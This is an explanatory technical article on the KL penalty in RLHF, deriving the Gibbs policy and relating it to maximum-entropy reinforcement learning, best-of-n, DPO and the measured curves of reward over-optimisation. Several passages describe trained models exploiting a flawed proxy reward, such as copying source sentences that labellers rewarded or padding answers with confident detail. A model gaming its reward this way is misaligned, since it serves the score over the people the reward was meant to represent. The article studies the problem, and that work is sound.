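# The KL penalty in RLHF as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning: the Gibbs policy, reward over-optimisation and the choice of penalty strength

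## Reward models, the KL penalty and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. This penalty is the KL divergence between the two language models, which measures how far the trained model has moved, multiplied by the KL coefficient β.

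Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older branch of the field, had already studied objectives of this form and found their exact solution. With that solution, one can calculate what a perfectly trained model would do at any β and compare the result with real training runs.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy.

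In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out the procedure for language models. They sampled responses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asked hired labellers to pick the best of four. They fitted a reward model to these picks, then trained the policy, starting from GPT-2, against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that raises the probability of responses that score well. Later pipelines usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first trained every policy on human-written demonstrations. The model at the start of reinforcement learning is the reference policy, π_ref, and a frozen copy of it stays available throughout training.

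Labellers compare responses instead of marking them because, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests, turns the comparisons into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the 2019 work's four-way choice, each option's probability is proportional to exp(r), which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options.

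The formula depends only on differences in score, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Gao and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward models so that the starting policy scored zero on average. The scale of the scores is also partly a convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, normalised theirs to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's samples. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward.

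The fitted score only approximates the true quality of a response, so it is called the proxy reward, and the true quality is called the gold reward (g). The two differ partly because human comparisons are noisy. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

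The rest of the gap comes from the labels themselves, so more data of the same kind would not close it. The summarising model in the same work learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the labels no longer matched the quality the researchers had meant to teach. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this as a general problem, arguing that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model at best correlates with performance in use.

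### KL divergence and the penalised objective

The KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained policy is an average log-ratio:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for this reference policy.

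The KL divergence depends on which policy's outputs are averaged over. RLHF averages over the trained policy's own outputs, which is also more convenient to estimate. Averaging over the reference policy's outputs would give 0.511 nats in the 90/10 case. The usual estimation method, described in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, is to sample a response from the trained policy, look up the probability of its tokens under both models, and add up the differences in log-probability.

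The penalised objective is then

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. In the two-response example, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and set β to 0.5. Staying at 50/50 scores 0.5. Always answering A earns the full reward but pays 0.347 for it, which leaves 0.653. The 90/10 policy does better than either, at 0.716. The exact optimum, the Gibbs policy, puts about 88% on A.

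Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near the range of text where the reward model is valid and to preserve variety. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers were judging only style. In some experiments they fixed β, at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. In others they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, or KL budget K, of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes K as its basic variable and finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

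### Best-of-n

A reward model can also steer output without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This shifts the distribution of responses towards high scores, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the reference policy is usually given as log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy can be calculated by ranking responses. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so larger divergences require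 many more samples. The 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues used in their largest test correspond to about 10 nats.

The ranking argument assumes that no two draws are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to exact when repeats are unlikely, meaning that n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Paragraph-long responses will often meet that condition. In the two-response example, which does not meet it, best-of-16 returns A unless all sixteen draws are B, so the true divergence is almost exactly 0.693 nats, well under half of what the formula gives.

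### Entropy, control and the descent of the penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and where the learner can observe its whole situation, some policy that always takes a single best action is optimal. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness:

E[r] + α H(π), with H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

The entropy H is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that gives every action the same probability. The weight α is the temperature. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) describes the resulting policies as spreading probability over actions of similar value, concentrating it on an action that is much better than the others, and never ruling any action out entirely.

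In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov looked for control problems with analytic solutions. He considered systems that move at random without control, and penalised the controller by the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled transition probabilities. Under this penalty, the optimal controller multiplies the uncontrolled probability of each next state by an exponential of that state's value, then renormalises.

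Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackled a different problem, inferring what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about from GPS records of their routes. Many distributions over routes fitted the records equally well. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those in the data. Under this distribution, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, put both lines of work into a single framework and took the name "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" from Ziebart's work.

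By then, researchers had already applied the KL version to generative models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy, and trained a second copy to follow rules of music theory while penalising its KL divergence from the frozen one. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. They worried that hand-written rewards are incomplete, so they used the frozen model to preserve what the network had learned from the data. Ziegler and colleagues credit this work for their penalty, but they replaced the music rules with a reward learned from people.

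An entropy bonus and a KL penalty are close relatives. Suppose there are N possible responses and the reference policy is uniform, giving each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(y) log[N π(y)] = log N − H(π),

and so

E[r] − β KL(π‖uniform) = E[r] + β H(π) − β log N.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward plus entropy at temperature β is the same problem as maximising reward minus a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. In the earlier example, where the reference was uniform, the 90/10 policy has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Jaques and colleagues make the same connection when they describe Ziebart's method as KL control with a "flat, improper prior". The prior is "improper" when there are infinitely many possibilities, because no uniform distribution over them can sum to one.

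With a real language model as the reference, the penalty splits into two parts:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y|x)].

RLHF is thus maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with an altered reward, r + β log π_ref, as Levine also observes for penalties that tie a policy to an earlier version of itself. The added term matters in language because nearly all possible strings are gibberish, and a bare entropy bonus would reward them as readily as varied prose. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so log N is about 260 nats for the 24-token continuations in the 2019 experiments. The β log π_ref term penalises the gibberish among these strings, since the reference model gives it very low probability.

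Levine shows that in a random environment, a naive version of the inference argument yields policies that behave as if they could control random outcomes. This problem does not arise in text generation, because the state after each token is the old text plus that token. The log-ratios of the individual tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response, and one can treat the whole response as a single action without losing anything.

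### Over-optimisation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. When labellers compared answers to similar questions, they preferred an answer with times for soft and hard yolks to a single number, and the reward model learned to give longer, more confident answers higher scores. Early in training the chatbot improves because it starts to give both times. With further training, it adds paragraphs on altitude and the choice of saucepan, and states everything with complete certainty. The score keeps rising, even though the person now has to search the answer for the number of minutes.

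This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers. He distinguishes the problem from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The egg chatbot would score just as highly on questions it had never seen, because the proxy reward itself is flawed. Gao and colleagues, who measured the rise and fall of the gold reward, connect over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, in the hope of stopping it near the point where quality peaks.

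Maximum-entropy theory might describe the proxy reward, describe true quality, or determine the penalty strength β, and success in one does not imply success in another. Describing the proxy reward means finding how much r a policy gains for each nat of divergence, which is mostly mathematics, though whether PPO gets close to the optimum is an empirical question. Describing true quality requires a further assumption about how the gold reward g is related to r, because g does not appear in the objective. Even a theory that described both correctly might not determine β, because the objective takes β as given. Current practice does not settle the choice of β either. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, trained with no KL penalty towards a reference policy, and he attributes the penalty's shrinking role partly to rewards that a program can verify, which are much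 harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

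## The Gibbs policy and what its temperature controls

The policy that maximises E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

This is the Gibbs policy, which some papers call the Boltzmann policy or an exponential tilt. The sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, response A has a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and response B has a weight of 0.5. Z is their sum, 4.19, so A's probability is 3.69/4.19, the 88% given earlier.

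### Deriving the optimum

The proof needs only algebra and one inequality. Fix a prompt and write the objective as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) add up to Z instead of 1. By the definition of the Gibbs policy, each of them equals Z π*(y). Making that substitution and taking the constant log Z out of the sum gives

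J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same (Gibbs' inequality), so π* is the unique optimum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) both give the proof in this form. The second paper adds that the objective over many prompts is an average of separate problems, so each prompt can be solved on its own. This assumes that the policy's distribution can be set independently for each prompt. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may not be able to reach the optimum on all of them at once.

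The identity also shows that any policy π scores exactly β KL(π‖π*) below the best possible score. In the two-response example, the best score, β log Z, is 0.717. Staying at 50/50 scores 0.217 below this, always answering A scores 0.063 below, and the 90/10 policy scores only 0.0009 below. When β is small, the objective is quite flat around its peak. At β = 0.05, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from π* has a penalised reward just 0.05 below the best, so two training runs with nearly equal scores can produce rather different models.

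*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the solution, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. In the example, A has a reward of 1, and the penalty term subtracts 0.283 because A is more likely than under the reference. B has a reward of 0, and the penalty term adds 0.717 because B is less likely. Both total 0.717, so moving probability from one to the other would not increase the objective.

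Fan also notes that the proof requires β to be positive, the policy to use only responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability, and the reference average of exp(r/β) to be finite. The last condition always holds if the reward has an upper limit, but it fails for a heavy-tailed reward, in which case Z is infinite and no Gibbs policy exists.

### The value of a prompt and of a partial response

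As β falls, the best achievable score, β log Z, rises from the reference policy's average reward towards the highest reward available. This quantity is called the soft value in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, because it is a smoothed maximum. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) derives it from the same inequality and identifies it with the one-step soft Bellman operator, the rule soft Q-learning algorithms use to update their value estimates.

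Language models produce one token at a time, so the Gibbs policy over whole responses has to translate into probabilities for the next token. Let V be the soft value of a partial response: β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish it. The Gibbs policy then chooses the next token with probability

π_ref(token) × exp([V after the token − V before it]/β).

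The difference in brackets is the token's advantage, the standard term for how much the value of an action exceeds the value of the situation it starts from. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) arrives at this form for agents that take many steps, and *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) describes the Boltzmann policy as the counterpart of the greedy policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. If choosing a token doubles the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings, the token's probability also doubles.

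Training is needed even though the optimum has an exact expression, because the token formula depends on V, and computing V for a partial response means averaging over every possible ending. Z is likewise a sum over every possible response. The reference policy and the reward model are enough to score any given response, but not to sample from π* directly.

### Limits, offsets and scale

As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every response, the weights all approach 1, and the Gibbs policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks, even a small difference in reward produces an enormous ratio of weights, and probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities under the reference.

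The Gibbs policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference gives zero. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) points out that this rules out little for image generators, because they give every image some probability. The same is true of a language model that samples from its full vocabulary. A more informative limit is that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. This cap is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

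Suppose one response scores one point above all others, and the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts. At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy makes it about seven times as likely, which is still only about seven in a million. The Gibbs policy gives it even odds only when β falls to 0.072, where exp(1/β) reaches a million.

Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies each response's weight and Z by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. This matters because fitting a reward model to comparisons leaves the constant undetermined. If a reward model adds two points to every answer to a cookery question, for example, the optimal policy does not change. The policy depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, and rescaling those differences does change it.

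### Reading a reward off a policy

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on this inversion. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, credit the idea to Rafailov and colleagues (2023) and go through the substitution. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses. Both have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, and with it the one term that nobody can compute. What remains is

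P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))])).

DPO adjusts the language model itself to maximise the probability that this formula gives to the recorded choices. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward.

In DPO, the policy has to move further to fit a given preference when β is smaller. If labellers choose y₁ over y₂ three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is log 3, or about 1.10, whatever the value of β. The two log-ratios must then differ by 1.10/β, which is 2.2 nats at β = 0.5 and 11 nats at β = 0.1.

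Any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the Gibbs policy for some reward, whatever the value of β. Yu and colleagues use this to infer a user's preferences without training the model. They add a line of attributes such as "Concise" or "Direct" to a prompt, treat the resulting change in the model's probabilities as an implicit reward, and pick the attributes that best explain the user's past choices. But because every such policy has an implicit reward, having one is not evidence that a model is optimal for any particular objective. The implicit reward matches the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum. Implicit rewards are also not comparable between prompts, because β log Z(x) varies with the prompt.

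Because exponentials multiply, successive rounds of training can be equivalent to a single round on a combined reward. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) train for helpfulness with coefficient β, then use the result as the new reference and train for a safety score with coefficient β/λ. In theory this yields the same policy as one run on helpfulness plus λ times safety, and the order of the two stages makes no difference. They note that the result does not carry over from this particular KL penalty to other measures of divergence.

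If someone trains twice on the same reward at the same β and replaces the reference with the latest model in between, they end up at the optimum for β/2. After ten rounds of training this way, the effective coefficient is β/10, even though each round applied the full penalty.

### How much proxy reward a nat buys

The partition function Z also fully determines the relation between proxy reward and KL divergence. In terms of the inverse temperature η = 1/β, Z is the average of exp(ηr) under the reference policy. At η = 0 the Gibbs policy equals the reference, and increasing η optimises the proxy reward more strongly.

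Differentiating log Z with respect to η brings down a factor of r inside the average:

d(log Z)/dη = Σ π_ref(y) r(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z = E[r],

where the mean is now over the Gibbs policy's responses. Differentiating again gives

dE[r]/dη = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r),

the variance of the reward under the current Gibbs policy. A variance cannot be negative, so stronger optimisation never lowers the mean proxy reward. The reward stops rising only when all the remaining responses score the same.

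For the divergence, the log-ratio of the Gibbs policy to the reference is ηr − log Z. Its average is

KL(π*‖π_ref) = η E[r] − log Z.

When this is differentiated, two terms cancel and leave dKL/dη = η Var(r). Dividing the change in reward by the change in divergence removes the variance as well:

dE[r]/dKL = 1/η = β.

So β is the proxy reward gained from the last nat of KL divergence. Training at β = 0.1 amounts to moving the policy away from the reference until another nat would add less than 0.1 points of reward. This holds for any reward and reference for which Z is finite.

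The two-response example confirms this. At β = 0.50 the Gibbs policy has a mean reward of 0.8808 and a divergence of 0.3278 nats, and at β = 0.49 these rise to 0.8850 and 0.3363. The reward therefore increases by 0.0042 for an extra 0.0085 nats, a rate of 0.495 per nat, which is halfway between the two coefficients. The average rate between the reference and β = 0.50 is much higher, at 1.16 per nat, because reward rises fastest per nat near the reference. A plot of proxy reward against KL divergence therefore has slope β at each point, starting almost vertical at the reference and flattening steadily as the divergence grows.

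One can estimate this curve without training anything. Ziegler and colleagues did so for a task whose reward was a known sentiment classifier. They drew many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(r/β). The weighted average of r estimates the Gibbs policy's reward, and the average weight estimates Z. The same samples can be used for every β. The method becomes impractical at larger divergences, because the responses that dominate the Gibbs policy rarely appear in samples from the reference policy. The required number of samples grows roughly as e to the power of the KL divergence, which is about 22,000 for 10 nats and nearly 500 million for 20. At the upper end of their range, the estimate required more samples than Ziegler and colleagues could practically draw.

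### Gaussian rewards and the square-root law

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The average of exp(ηr) over a bell curve has a known form, and

log Z = ημ + η²σ²/2.

The first derivative gives a mean reward of μ + ησ², so the gain over the reference is σ²/β. The second derivative is σ² whatever η is. Optimisation therefore slides the bell curve upwards without narrowing it. The divergence works out as

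KL = σ²/(2β²),

and eliminating β between the two results gives

gain = σ √(2 KL).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 points and the divergence is 2 nats. Halving β to 0.25 doubles the gain to 4 points but quadruples the divergence to 8 nats.

Best-of-n comes close to the Gibbs policy's optimal reward. Best-of-19 has a divergence of 2.0 nats by the usual formula, and its average reward is 1.84 when rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The Gibbs policy averages 2 at the same divergence.

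No training method can beat the square-root law when rewards have tails no fatter than a bell curve's. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that σ√(2 KL) is a ceiling for every policy in that case, including best-of-n. The loss identity gives a short way to see it. No policy scores above β log Z, so for any policy and any β,

E[r] ≤ β log Z + β KL(π‖π_ref).

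If the reward's tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, β log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β), so the gain over μ is at most σ²/(2β) + β KL. This bound holds for every β and is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals σ√(2 KL).

A better algorithm therefore cannot raise the ceiling, although a different reference policy can. Mroueh shows that for somewhat fatter (sub-gamma) tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to the divergence itself. Bounded rewards always satisfy the original condition, but Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output is unbounded. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy reward rose roughly as the square root of KL, which suggests that the bell curve is often a fair approximation.

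The Gaussian approximation is most reliable near the reference policy. For small η, log Z depends on the reward only through its mean and variance, so the gain initially follows the square-root curve for every light-tailed reward. Further from the reference, the gain depends on the shape of the reward's upper tail. Taken literally, the Gaussian formulas predict a gain of 10 points at 50 nats for the news summaries of Ziegler and colleagues, where β was 0.1 and the rewards had a variance of 1. A Gaussian draw ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability below 10⁻²³, so no feasible number of samples could show whether real rewards remain Gaussian that far out.

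Such predictions also need care because the σ in these formulas is the spread among responses to one prompt, whereas the usual normalisation sets the variance to 1 across all prompts together. If half of that variance comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, σ² for a single prompt is only 0.5. At β = 0.5, the gain is then 1 point at a KL divergence of 1 nat, instead of 2 points at 2 nats.

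### Pass/fail rewards and the log-odds law

Many current systems train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a solution passes its tests. The reward is then 1 or 0. If the reference passes a given prompt with probability q, the passing responses have a total weight of q exp(1/β), and the failing ones have 1 − q. The odds of passing under the Gibbs policy are therefore

p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × q/(1 − q).

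In logarithms, the log-odds rise by 1/β on every prompt, easy or hard. Bhatnagar states this as a prediction and tests it on an image generator. At β = 0.5 the odds grow by a factor of 7.4, with these results:

| Pass rate of the reference | Pass rate of the Gibbs policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.06 |

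The same shift in log-odds changes the pass rate by very different amounts across prompts. A prompt that the reference almost never solves stays mostly unsolved, and one that it nearly always solves has little room to improve. Most of the gain and most of the divergence come from the prompts in between.

Unlike the Gaussian curve, this one has an endpoint. As β falls to zero, the policy approaches the reference restricted to its passing responses. This limiting policy always passes, and its divergence from the reference is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats for a 10% base rate. Further divergence cannot raise the pass rate. The Gibbs policy always keeps passing responses in the same relative proportions as the reference, so it preserves the reference's variety among correct answers.

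Bhatnagar also converts the law into a number of samples. Someone who draws N responses from the reference and can recognise a correct one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. On hard prompts this is close to Nq, while the Gibbs policy's pass rate is close to exp(1/β) q, so one response from the trained model is about as likely to succeed as exp(1/β) draws from the reference. At β = 0.5 that is a little over seven draws. The number is smaller on easier prompts. With a base rate of 10%, fewer than six draws match the trained model's 45% pass rate.

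### Fixed penalty or fixed budget

Instead of fixing the coefficient β, one can fix a KL budget K and maximise expected reward within it. For a single prompt, both approaches give the same set of policies. As β falls, the KL divergence of the Gibbs policy rises continuously from zero to its value when only the highest-reward responses remain, so each budget in that range corresponds to exactly one β. The inequality E[r] ≤ β log Z + β KL shows that no policy within the budget can have an expected reward above β log Z + βK, and the Gibbs policy at the matching β attains this bound. For Gaussian rewards, the matching β is σ/√(2K).

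Doubling all the rewards at a fixed β produces a more strongly optimised policy, whereas under a fixed KL budget the matching β also doubles and the policy stays the same. A budget therefore carries over more easily from one reward model to another.

With many prompts, the optimal policy depends on whether the cap applies to the average divergence or to each prompt separately. Mroueh caps the average, so a single multiplier applies to all prompts, as with a fixed β. Take two prompts whose rewards are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 1, the first gains 1 point for 0.5 nats and the second gains 4 points for 2 nats, which averages 2.5 points for 1.25 nats. If each prompt is instead held to 1.25 nats, the gains are 1.58 and 3.16, and the average falls to 2.37. At that point, the reward rises by 0.63 points per additional nat on the first prompt and 1.26 on the second, so shifting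 some divergence from the first to the second would raise the total.

Using the same β for every prompt therefore gives the most proxy reward for a given average divergence. It also moves the policy furthest on the prompts where the reward model's scores differ most between responses, whether or not the responses really differ in quality. Capping the divergence on each prompt gives less proxy reward but limits how far the policy can move on any one prompt.

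Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues built compares the measured divergence with the target at each step, limits the relative error to 20% either way, and changes β by a tenth of that error, so β moves by at most 2% per step. Because the controller acts on the divergence averaged over prompts, training should converge to the same family of policies as with a fixed coefficient.

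They built it because runs with different random seeds and the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In theory, the optimum for a given reward model and reference has only one divergence at each β, so unless the runs used different reward models, some of them had not reached the optimum.

### The gold reward

The curve of proxy reward against KL divergence depends only on how the proxy scores are distributed over the reference policy's responses, not on the responses' true quality. Suppose one reward model assigns each response a fixed random score from a standard normal distribution, regardless of its content. It would have the same Z as an excellent reward model whose scores happened to follow the same distribution. At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy would raise the average proxy score by 2 points at a KL divergence of 2 nats in either case, and β would still be the rate at which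 proxy reward increases per nat at that point.

To say what happens to anything other than the proxy, one has to know how it varies together with the proxy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general formula. For any score s, which could be the length of a response or its gold reward,

E[s] under π* − E[s] under π_ref = Cov(s, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. For the random reward model the covariance with quality is zero, so quality stays where it was while the proxy climbs.

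The loss identity also has a counterpart for a mistaken reward. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) judge a model by the penalised objective with the gold reward g in place of the proxy r. Training to the optimum for r instead of g lowers this objective by exactly β KL(π_r‖π_g), where π_r and π_g are the Gibbs policies for the two rewards. Evaluating this loss requires information about g, and they concentrate on getting it efficiently by choosing which responses to send to experts for labelling before the optimisation begins.

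## How over-optimisation was measured and what the KL penalty did to it

Researchers must judge a policy's output at many points during training to see its true quality rise and fall. The differences between neighbouring points are small, so collecting enough human judgements would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a large reward model and used its score as the gold reward. Most later studies of over-optimisation copy their design.

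### A reward model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. It scored pairs of responses that the policy had written to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs this way, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap imitates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

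The design defines the gold scores as the truth, so it leaves out errors where labels misrepresent what people want, as happened when labellers rewarded copied summaries. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 responses, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was slightly better than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts jump around like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

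### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy as d = √KL. They found that two formulas described the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted and differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but neither is the KL coefficient. The a term is a gain proportional to √KL, as in the square-root law for proxy reward, and the b term is the shortfall, which grows with distance.

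Setting the slope to zero puts the turning point at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, where the gain is a²/(4b), and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the gain is b·d. The RL curve also declines more gently, losing its whole gain at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its turning point, compared with four times for best-of-n.

The RL turning point is hard to estimate precisely because it depends exponentially on a/b. Raising a/b from 3 to 3.5 moves it from 55 to 148 nats, but moves the best-of-n turning point by only 36%.

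Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the RL formula after trying several. A version with log(1 + d) extrapolated much worse, and a power law needed an extra constant. The chosen formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they note that it probably fails there. It must fail there if gold scores are light-tailed, because the square-root ceiling then applies to the gold reward too and limits its slope near the reference policy.

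They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grew close to the square-root law, but a straight line in d fitted it poorly, and their fits underestimated it when extrapolated to larger divergences. This is consistent with the Gibbs theory, which predicts a simple curve only for special reward distributions.

### Proxy size, data, policy size and method

With larger proxies, the turning point came later and was higher. In best-of-n, both constants, *a* and *b*, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, every proxy could be fitted with the same value of *a*, while *b* fell as the proxies grew.

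More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for the shortage. Validation loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. The gold reward after optimisation followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

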